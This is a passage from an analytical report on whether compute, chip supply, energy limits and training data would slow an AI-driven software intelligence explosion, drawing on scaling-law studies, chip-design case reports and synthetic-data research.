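Without that factor, the other gains in the table multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, and the total becomes 5 to 15 instead of 6 to 16. The change is small because Davidson and Houlden had already cut four orders of magnitude from the upper end to allow for overlap. But the remaining factors may overlap too, so the upper end of the new range is probably still too high.

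## Learning more from each experiment

A company short of compute for experiments can also try to learn what it needs from fewer or smaller tests. This is the most disputed part of the bottleneck argument. Critics expect useful tests to grow along with frontier models and use up whatever compute better software saves.

Even a comparison of two designs usually takes more than two training runs, because a good design can look bad with the wrong settings. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares an older and a newer activation function, a formula that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. The researchers trained a small language model with each function at several learning rates, which set the size of the adjustments a model makes during training. The newer function reached the same accuracy with about 15% less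 compute.

Testing changes one at a time can exaggerate their value. Based on separate tests, four updates to the original transformer design should together have made training 3.43 times more efficient, but when combined they made it only 1.33 times more efficient. So researchers also have to test combinations, which takes more runs.

### Avoiding wasted runs

Most research ideas fail. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 changes that made training faster.

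More thinking could prevent some of this waste. In an example with invented numbers, a full test uses one unit of compute and one idea in ten works.

| What the company does | Compute for each successful idea |
|---|---|
| Runs every test in full, and loses one run in five to a bug | 12.5 units |
| Finds the bugs before starting a run | 10 units |
| Also picks better ideas, so that one in five works | 5 units |
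| Also stops failing runs a fifth of the way through | 1.8 units |

Together these steps cut the compute needed to find a good idea about sevenfold. But as long as a good idea needs one full run, it takes at least one unit of compute, so even perfect judgement would cut the total at most 12.5-fold.

AI systems may already help pick research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much compute the better choices saved. Savings of a hundredfold or more would have to come from running smaller tests.

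### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how a method will perform in a large run. A scaling law is a formula fitted to small runs that describes how a model's loss falls as training grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and some of it is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. In Gundlach and colleagues' transformer runs, each tenfold increase in compute reduced the avoidable part by about 20%.

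Suppose method A follows that pattern, while method B starts out worse but improves by 25% with each tenfold increase.

| Calculations in the training run | Avoidable loss with A | Avoidable loss with B | Compute A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Half as much |
| 10^17 | 2.4 | 2.4 | The same |
| 10^18 | 1.9 | 1.8 | About 2 times as much |
| 10^21 | 1.0 | 0.8 | About 14 times as much |

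A researcher who ran only the smallest test would reject B. After running the first three, the researcher would see that B improves faster and could predict its 14-fold advantage without doing the last run, which uses a thousand times more compute than the third.

The prediction depends on the assumption that the pattern continues. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small models alone can't confirm this, so further tests at a larger scale are needed. Most scaling laws predict loss, which changes smoothly with model size, but some abilities emerge only in larger models and are hard to predict from small runs.

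An early scaling law went wrong in this way. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from fairly small runs that developers with more compute should spend most of it on bigger models rather than more data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues report that later work traced the error to the small size of the models, a mistake in counting their parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and a fixed warm-up period at the start of each run. They calculate that the two recommendations perform about equally well at moderate scales, but that the gap grows with scale, and following the older one wastes nearly nine-tenths of the compute in the largest runs they consider.

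### How many near-frontier experiments a company can run

Davidson argues in the Forethought note that better software allows more experiments, and expects critics to reply that only near-frontier ones count, such as tests that use 1% of a company's compute. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these as

E = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

where the extrapolation factor x is 1 if a test has to be as large as the frontier training run, and 1,000 if a test a thousandth of that size is just as informative.

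The next table starts with 90 units of experiment compute and 10 of training compute, roughly the split that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. The number of chips stays fixed, but the compute columns show effective compute, so their values double when software becomes twice as efficient.

| | Experiment compute | Training compute | E if x starts at 1 | E if x starts at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
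| Start | 90 | 10 | 9 | 9,000 |
| Software doubles in efficiency, and the company trains a more capable model | 180 | 20 | 9 | 9,000 |
| The same, but the company keeps its frontier model at the old capability | 180 | 10 | 18 | 18,000 |
| The same as the second row, but x also doubles | 180 | 20 | 18 | 18,000 |

In the second row, the efficiency gain cancels out. A high x gives the company far more tests at the start, but it does not make the number grow. If near-frontier experiments are essential, software alone can increase their supply only when the company holds its frontier fixed or research keeps raising x.

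Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and that more research might improve these extrapolations. But they add that small runs may be of little help in predicting what works at ever larger scales.

### Whether research can raise x

The most direct evidence comes from studies of training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared language models of many sizes trained on different data. It found that changing the data affected the predictions of small and large models in very similar ways, even when the small models were 175 times smaller. Models 370 times smaller were a poor guide. For this kind of question, an x of 175 looks realistic, but 1,000 does not.

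That limit depends partly on technique. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to check whether small models rank data recipes in the same order as large ones. With the usual learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. Lowering the small models' learning rate improved the agreement on nearly every measure. This change raised x, because it made runs of the same size more informative, but a takeoff would need a long series of such improvements.

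AI agents have had mixed results in applying findings from small models to larger ones. When Karpathy applied his agent's 20 changes to a larger model, training sped up by 11%, but Fortune notes that this model was still fairly small. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million parameters and then with 22 million. Several of its findings reversed. For example, removing mixup, a technique that blends training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small model, while adding it raised accuracy by 0.77 points in the larger one. The agent did not recheck its old findings until a person prompted it. The larger model also sorted images into 100 classes instead of 10, so size may not have caused the reversals.

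Findings about the software around a model may carry over more easily. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent repeatedly improved its own harness, the program that gives a model its tools and organises its work. The selection process used only Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, but the improved harness also helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the new harness, while Fable 5 scored 1796 with the old one. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. These results support Davidson's argument that some routes to better AI need few large experiments.

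Even if small tests are very informative, their results still need to be confirmed in larger runs. Suppose a company tests every idea in a small run and repeats the promising ones in a frontier-size run. The table shows how many ideas it can test with the compute of one frontier run.

| Share of ideas repeated at full size | Small tests a thousandth of frontier size | Small tests a millionth of frontier size |
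|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |

If one idea in a hundred needs confirmation in a large run, cutting the compute for small tests by a factor of a thousand raises the total number of ideas tested by only about a tenth, because the large runs are now the bottleneck. A company can relieve it by confirming many changes in one run, as Karpathy did with 20. But changes interact, so if the combined run does worse than expected, researchers may need more large runs to find out which changes to drop.

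### Methods that pay off only at scale

Small tests are least useful if the best methods show their value only in large runs. The 6,930-fold efficiency gain in Tadepalli's calibration comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues. They found that most of the progress they could explain came from the correction to Kaplan's scaling law and from the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM.

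They trained modern transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. In the smallest runs, of about 10^15 calculations, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM. By around 10^17 calculations, it was about 26 times as efficient. Extending the two curves to 2 × 10^23 calculations, their figure for the 2025 frontier, makes the transformer 846 times as efficient, even without later refinements. Most of the other changes they tested gave modest gains that were about the same at every size.

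Cunningham and colleagues cite this study for the yearly gains given earlier, 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times at the frontier. Over eleven years, these compound to about 90-fold and 24,000-fold. The frontier figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and nobody has trained an LSTM at frontier scale to check it. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

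*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a review of published methods and a few tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that help at every size together made training 3.5 times more efficient, compared with 10 to 50 times or more for the transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, attracted little notice in 2019 because its developers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but it later became important in large ones. Josephson estimates that methods that need large scale have produced perhaps 99% of all efficiency gains, though the team relied mostly on the literature to classify the methods.

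In a Forethought podcast from November 2026, James Tillman and Davidson discuss what this means for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* sets out the argument at length and also covers mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised parts but use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted these as a twofold gain at any size. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 calculations, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20-fold at 10^20. These estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

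Forethought then asks how fast efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at the frontier rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For training runs held at 10^18 calculations, the same innovations raised efficiency only 155-fold, doubling it every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the transformer, so progress from other sources was much slower still.

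The same may be true of newer methods. When a model learns by attempting problems and getting feedback on its answers, it has to solve some of them before it can learn anything, so the method works badly on weak models. Forethought knows of no clean measurement of this effect. Small experiments can also lead to the opposite error. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering out poor training data helps in small runs, but that not filtering at all works best with enough compute.

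Chan and colleagues accept that past growth in compute probably biases estimates of the returns to research, r, upwards. If correcting for this bias scaled r down by the ratio between the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues give for frontier and small scale, the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.5 and 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

But the slow rate applies to small runs, and a takeoff would hold compute fixed at a high level. A company with 2025's chips in 2017 would have gained the transformer's full 846-fold advantage as soon as it adopted the design. Forethought suggests that if larger runs make new methods usable, a software intelligence explosion that began with runs of 10^32 calculations might find many that do not work at 10^27. Because the best methods seem to depend on scale, past rates are a poor guide to the rate during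 a takeoff, which could be lower or higher.

The transformer is also weaker evidence that large experiments are needed than it first appears. Its advantage was sixfold even in tiny runs, and Gundlach and colleagues saw that advantage grow across runs that differed only about a hundredfold in size. AI researchers who measured every promising idea at several small sizes might notice the same pattern, though it would be harder for them than for Gundlach and colleagues, who already knew which design had won. Mixture-of-experts models are a less favourable case because their complicated routing makes them hard to build and measure at small scale.

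### Near-frontier experiments have become scarcer

Davidson's historical reply is that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer without slowing algorithmic progress. Published growth rates support the first part, that these experiments have become scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the supply of AI chips, while Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.2-fold a year for the compute in frontier training runs. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs the world's AI chips could perform would fall by about a fifth each year, or by nine-tenths in a decade. Neither rate has been constant, so this is only a rough check. For E to stay level, x would have had to rise by about 27% a year.

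Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company is now enormous by earlier standards. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows 4.2-fold a year, an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run uses as much compute as a whole frontier run did a little under five years earlier. Such experiments may be large enough to show which methods improve with scale. On this view, an experiment's absolute size matters more than its size relative to the frontier. That would help a company with a fixed stock of chips, because its experiments would not need to keep growing. But it would also mean that past progress depended on growing compute, which a software intelligence explosion would lack.

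The second half of Davidson's reply is also less secure than it seems. A few discoveries could produce steady measured progress if they became more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identical transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year, although nobody has invented anything new. A shortage of near-frontier experiments could therefore have slowed discovery without affecting the usual statistics.

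### Holding the frontier fixed

The other reply is that a company could stop making its frontier model more capable for a while, as in the third row of the table for E. Suppose the model takes 10^26 calculations to train, and software then becomes a thousand times more efficient. Training an equally capable model would then take 10^23 calculations, so the company could run a thousand times as many full-sized tests.

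This postpones the need to extrapolate. When the company uses all its training compute again, it will be applying methods developed in runs of 10^23 calculations to a run of 10^26, so it will need small tests to be a reliable guide to runs a thousand times larger, an x of 1,000. It could check this with an occasional large run during the freeze. With the 90 to 10 split above, each check at 10^26 would use a ninth of the compute available for experiments over the time that one frontier run takes. The freeze would still have given the company a much larger workforce to study the extrapolation problem.

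The freeze could also run out of useful discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that, better algorithms achieve nothing until the company has more training compute. Automated researchers might discover excellent methods under these conditions and be unable to use them.

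Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt such a strict limit. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute, but automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to do so. Academic groups, which have few chips, already look for such methods to some extent, but the largest gains so far have come from methods that work best in large runs.

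## Designing and producing more chips

A company whose best new methods need larger training runs can also obtain more chips or better ones. AI systems could help through two feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips, which run more AI systems. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build chip factories, and the extra chips run more AI systems and earn money for more factories. Neither loop is part of a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens with a fixed stock of chips.

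### From a design to a running machine

A new chip design goes through six stages before the chips do useful work. The times in the table for the later stages are rough. A company can prepare the building and its power supply while a factory makes the chips.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers write the circuits as code and arrange them on the chip | 18 to 24 months, with verification |
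| Verification | Engineers simulate the chip to find errors before anyone manufactures it | Included above |
| Manufacture | A factory builds up the circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps | A few months |
| Packaging | A specialist plant joins the processor to its memory | Weeks |
| Data centre | Builders put up the building, cooling and network | A year or more |
| Power | The site gets a grid connection or its own generators | One year to several |

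Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview on a Chinese business site, reports that AI is reducing chip design time to less than a year. One example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, which puts tape-out around the end of 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to install a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. On that schedule, getting from tape-out to large-scale use will take longer than the design did.

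This limits the gain from speeding up design. Suppose design and verification take 18 months and everything afterwards takes 12. If AI systems cut design and verification to 5 months, the total falls from 30 months to 17. If they made both instant, the total would still be 12 months.

Companies can work on several generations of a chip at once. OpenAI is well into designing a second version of Jalapeño and has begun planning a third, so new versions could appear more often than the total time for one version suggests. But the AI systems that design each version have to run on chips that are already installed, so overlapping the work does not shorten the wait before a better chip can help design its successors.

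The chip-production loop has to start with building a factory. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses an estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The factory also needs specialised equipment, such as lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which may have to expand its own plants first.

### AI in chip design

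The best-known AI system for chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which learns by trial and error to arrange the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a paper by AlphaChip's developers, reports that the system produced "superhuman" layouts for three generations of Google's AI chips and for its data-centre processors.

Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), since revised, compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Simulated annealing produced better layouts with much less computing, including on a test design with 532 blocks. AlphaChip's developers object that critics' experiments departed from the published method. In response to such objections, the revised assessment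 includes tests that start from the trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024.

Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that a method that uses less compute would have done worse. The dispute also matters little for takeoff. Both methods are automatic and arranging blocks is only one step in chip design, so the time to a finished chip would be similar whichever method is better.

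Language models can work on more of the design because they can write and revise the circuit code itself. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's models optimised circuits in Jalapeño and improved several processor designs based on the open RISC-V standard. OpenAI also helped AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, with the design of its upcoming flagship GPU. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports a 14% gain in a combined measure of power, performance and area, and says that the companies did a year of development in less than five months.

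A 14% gain is valuable to a chip company but small compared with the growth in AI computing power. If all of it became extra speed, it would equal about six weeks of growth at the 3.3-fold annual rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The time saved may matter more if AMD can save as much time on each new generation.

Start-ups have reported larger gains on smaller chips. In an August press release, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified Redwood, a chip for running AI models in devices such as robots, in under two weeks. Two people wrote the specification. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* gives the company's projected performance as 1.75 times the speed of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, with 1.9 times less power. Nobody has manufactured Redwood yet, and it runs only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other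 chips.

Architect Labs also says that it can redesign and verify a chip within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for whole-chip tests, which have to wait for commercial design software to run. So even within the design stage, running this software limits how much time faster thinking can save.

The AlphaChip team founded another start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, which Huxiu reports is valued at $4 billion. The company aims to create a loop in which AI designs chips that then run better AI. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a general version of the language model behind its design platform. The reported results are for coding tasks and do not include an improvement to any chip.

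There is now evidence that AI speeds up chip design. By July 2026, OpenAI had credited its models with part of Jalapeño's fast design, though it also credited Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own software and hardware engineers. The AMD result is clearer evidence. But AMD's improved chip is not yet on sale, and Jalapeño is only starting to reach data centres. Karthik Tadepalli remarked that same month that there was no evidence of AI accelerating chips. His remark is now out of date for chip design, but nothing published since then shows that AI has made the supply of chips grow faster.

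Jalapeño also cannot replace the chips OpenAI uses for training, so the company still depends on Nvidia and others, as Axios points out. It could help with training indirectly by taking over inference from chips that can do both.

### Why new chips take time to matter

Better software improves every chip a company owns, while a better chip design improves only the chips it buys afterwards. GATE expresses this in an equation for the growth of effective compute, C, which is the stock of computing power adjusted for software efficiency:

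dC/dt = g × C − δ × C + I × H × S

Here S is software efficiency and g is its growth rate. I is the rate of investment in new chips, H is hardware efficiency (the computing power each dollar buys), and δ is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year, about 30%. Software growth multiplies the whole stock, C, while H appears only in the term for new purchases.

Suppose a company has 100 units of effective compute and keeps the same number of chips, replacing 30% of them each year. The table compares the effect of doubling software efficiency today with the effect of doubling the speed of new chips from today on.

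| Improvement | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software twice as efficient | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| New chips twice as fast | 100 | 130 | 151 | 166 |

The difference is smaller for a company that is expanding quickly. If it tripled its number of chips within a year, the new ones would make up more than three-quarters of the total. AI companies have been growing at about this rate, so the slow replacement of old chips probably delays them less than designing and manufacturing new ones does.

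### Surer loops that take longer

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how likely each loop is to keep AI progress accelerating. As before, progress accelerates if the returns, r, are above 1.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance that it is enough alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | About 50% | |
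| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | About 80% | About 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from an estimate that r was recently about 5, counting all spending on hardware research. It assumes that thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which reduces r to 3. It then doubles r to 6 because better chips also allow a company to train more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest discoveries will run out. The estimate might need to be lower still, since some experts think current chip technology is near its limits. Several of these steps are guesses, but even half the final estimate would be well above 1.

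For chip production, r equals 1 if robots can do all the work of building factories, because twice as many robots can then build twice as many factories and robots. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it again, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

Forethought adds the values of r when loops work together, so the combined odds are higher. If the loops were independent, odds of 50% and 65% for the first two would give at least an 82% chance that one of them was enough, rather than 75%. But the same problem could weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra computing power does little to make AI systems more intelligent, neither better chips nor more chips will help much.

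The chip-production loop is the most likely to succeed because it mostly repeats something people already know how to do. It is also the slowest, because each new factory takes years to build, while a company can copy a software improvement to all its machines almost at once. The value of r doesn't include this delay. With an r of 4, later gains come faster than earlier ones, but the first could still take several years.

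The odds also assume that robots can do all the physical work and that neither regulation nor culture slows anything down, so Forethought expects the true chances to be lower.

### Steady growth in chips

The world's stock of AI chips is already growing by roughly the same percentage each year. Tadepalli argues that this growth does not make a software intelligence explosion more likely than in calculations that assume a fixed stock.

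Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. An explosion requires that sum to keep rising. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, effective compute doubles about every four months, compared with nine months from software alone, but the doubling time stays constant. The growth rate can rise only if software progress speeds up, which an explosion from software alone would also require, or if growth in chips speeds up, which would need one of the hardware loops.

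One objection is that more chips also allow more research, and so lead to better software. The earlier growth equation held the stock of compute, C, fixed, and letting C grow includes part of this effect. If r is below 1 and AI systems do all the research, software eventually grows at a constant rate, which is r/(1−r) times the growth rate of chips (with both rates in logarithms). If chips grow 3.3-fold a year, software also grows 3.3-fold a year when r is 0.5, and about 120-fold a year when r is 0.8.

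Tadepalli's conclusion holds because the rate stops rising. But steady growth in chips could make software progress extremely fast if r were only slightly too low for an explosion. The 120-fold figure is probably much too high, because the equation leaves out the need for experiments.

### The energy each calculation uses

Chip technology also has physical limits. GATE cites an estimate that conventional silicon chips can never do more than about 4 × 10^15 calculations per joule of energy. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Jalapeño does up to 13.4 × 10^15 four-bit calculations per second at 700 watts, or 1.9 × 10^13 per joule. The estimated limit is about 200 times higher. With more precise eight-bit numbers, Jalapeño does about a quarter as many calculations, so the limit is about 800 times higher.

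This leaves eight to ten doublings of energy efficiency, with the later ones probably harder. In GATE, hardware progress slows in proportion to the number of doublings left before its limit. If energy efficiency followed the same rule and could improve another 200-fold, progress would run at half its potential speed after a 14-fold gain. If r started at 4 and fell steadily to zero at the limit, it would drop below 1 after a gain of about 50-fold. Better chips could add a great deal to a takeoff, but they could not keep it accelerating indefinitely. Cheaper manufacturing could still help after that, because the limit is on energy efficiency, not price.

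Once chips stop getting more efficient, more computing uses more energy and gives off more heat. GATE limits the world's total to 2 × 10^38 calculations a year, the number that chips at the efficiency ceiling could do with 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. One Jalapeño running at full speed for a year would do about one part in 470 trillion of that. A shortage of power stations and grid connections would hold back a takeoff long before the planet's capacity to lose heat did.

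### Other companies in the supply chain

An AI company can move its automated researchers between software problems in minutes, but it has much less control over hardware. Even for its own chip, OpenAI relies on Broadcom to turn the design into silicon. According to Fortune (2026), TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the chip and Canada's Celestica builds the servers. Other companies make the memory and factory equipment and build the data centres.

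Greenblatt and Mallen argue that an AI developer trying to increase the world's production of computing power more than tenfold would need new factories and would depend on many other companies, at a time when everyone could see how powerful its AI was. They expect this to slow the takeoff and spread power more widely. The second premise of the bottleneck argument, that AI researchers can move quickly to the scarcest input, is therefore weaker for chips than for software.

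Information is also spread across the chain. Huxiu points out that most real chip designs are private, so outside developers have little to train their models on. Established companies have less reason to share their data with a start-up that sells its own chips, because they see it as a competitor.

High profits would give suppliers a strong reason to cooperate. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. Investment in chips could then reach trillions of dollars. But money buys less when everyone expands at once. GATE includes a formula in which costs rise steeply with the speed of expansion. With illustrative settings (an exponent of 3 and a scale factor of 1), doubling the world's stock of chips in a year would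 raise the price of each new chip to 2.3 times the normal price, and tripling it would raise the price to 4.3 times normal.

The memory shortage of 2026 shows how a bottleneck can move from one part of the supply chain to another. AI processors need a lot of fast memory (each Jalapeño chip has 216 gigabytes), so as AI companies bought more processors, memory became scarce too.

AI companies can relieve their memory shortage for a while by outbidding phone and PC makers. But this only moves existing memory from one buyer to another, so lasting growth in supply requires new memory factories.

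AI research can also reduce how much memory models need. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about half a terabyte at four bits per parameter, half of what it needs at eight. Engineers can make this change much sooner than they can build a new factory, but they can halve the number of bits at most twice more, to two and then to one.

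## Generating new training data

More chips would not help a company that had run out of useful training data. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, and the supply of that text grows slowly. But AI systems can make data for themselves more directly than they can make any other input.

### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | What a model learns from it | Why it may run short |
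|---|---|---|
| Internet text | Language and general knowledge | Large models already use a sizeable share of it |
| Expert demonstrations | How a skilled person does a task, step by step | Experts are expensive, and nobody can demonstrate an ability that no person has |
| Tasks with automatic checking | How to reach a result that a program can confirm | Someone has to build each task and its checker |
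| Feedback from the physical world | What works outside a computer | Experiments are slow and costly, and their results are noisy |

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the same text more than once. According to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*, Epoch AI expected developers to run out in two to eight years. Chan and colleagues, who still relied on this work in September 2026, conclude that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a Chinese model trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 39 trillion of them from text-only sources. Tripling that amount twice would exceed Epoch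 AI's central estimate.

AI companies already pay experts to create training data that the internet lacks. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Developers also depend on experts to create practice tasks for models. Peter McIntyre's company builds these tasks for several leading AI developers, including some that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, McIntyre says that the supply of top specialists for this work is limited and that rushing it produces "slop".

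Davidson distinguishes between needing more of the same data (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality) and examples of skills the data leaves out (coverage). A company with a trillion lines of code could still have almost no record of how a good researcher decides to abandon a project.

### From attempts to training data

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem once in every ten attempts. A company has it attempt each of 1,000 problems 20 times, and a program compares the answers with the known ones and discards the wrong attempts. About 88% of the problems will have at least one correct solution, and the company trains the model on these solutions. (Reinforcement learning, the more common method, also uses the failures, by making the steps that led to them less likely.) The model improves, and the company repeats the process. After several rounds the model solves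 nearly every problem, so it has little more to learn from them and the company needs harder ones.

Each attempt uses inference compute. Chan and colleagues allow half a million tokens for a day-long research task, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would use about 50 million tokens per success. If OpenAI spent all of its ten trillion tokens a day on such attempts, it would get 200,000 successes a day. Relieving a shortage of data can therefore make a shortage of compute worse. According to guesses reported by Transformer, AI companies already use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

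### Practice tasks built by AI systems

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one 32-billion-parameter model both create programming tasks and solve them. The model received real codebases without any bug descriptions or instructions for running tests.

1. The model works out how to test the code, introduces a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it.
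2. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original code, that the bug makes some of them fail, and that every file the model changed contributes to the bug.
3. Another copy of the model sees the missing tests and tries to repair the code.
4. Some failed repairs become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes that programmers make by accident.

The repairer scores 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug's creator scores −0.8 if the model always or never repairs the bug. Otherwise the creator scores 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug that the model repairs 10% of the time scores 0.82, and one that it repairs half the time scores 0.1.

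Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also did better throughout training than a version that practised on the same codebases with human-written problem descriptions and tests.

People still contributed a good deal. When Wei and colleagues asked the model for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes. It learned more after they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes. Rewarding bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference, perhaps because a single success rate gives the model little information about how to make a better bug. The method also needs real codebases, since a model that practised only with a programming language's rules could not learn what people have built with that language.

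AI systems also make many faulty tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested AI-generated websites on which agents practise using the web, and found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Three rounds of automatic checking and repair raised this to 90.7%, and further rounds helped little. Agents learned more on the repaired sites, because failure there usually meant that the agent had made a mistake. Tasks can also look harder than they are. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that tasks written in a single pass often have convoluted wording but are easy for a model of similar ability to solve.

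DeepSeek divides this work among several agents. One picks a starting point in a software project, another builds the task and removes clues to the solution, and others attempt it. An inspector then looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek also trains its model to build better tasks, though it calls this ability "far from perfect". *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits essentially all the gains from later training stages to such data and environments, because the training method was standard.

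That is the developer's own assessment, but an earlier experiment supports part of it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning on AI-generated tasks alone substantially improved a model's results on three tests of tool use. Other developers seem to work similarly. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds that reports on five leading families of open models all describe synthetic data as central to agent training, but do not explain in detail how the developers made it.

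### Davidson's argument

These methods turn existing human work into practice tasks for AI systems. DeepSeek, for example, starts from public code and from its employees' and partners' work sessions. But a takeoff would have to continue after AI systems had surpassed that work. Davidson argues from roughly five premises that it could.

1. A software intelligence explosion does not need ever more data. It consists of reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

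2. AI companies can make data for AI research because the work happens in their own offices. They can see where their systems fail and build demonstrations, tests and practice tasks for those weaknesses. Human experts can help at first.

3. Data can become better than anything human experts produce, though improving it gets harder past that point. Until then, developers extract skills that already exist in people's heads or in software. Afterwards, AI systems have to think for a long time to construct better examples. This is possible because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

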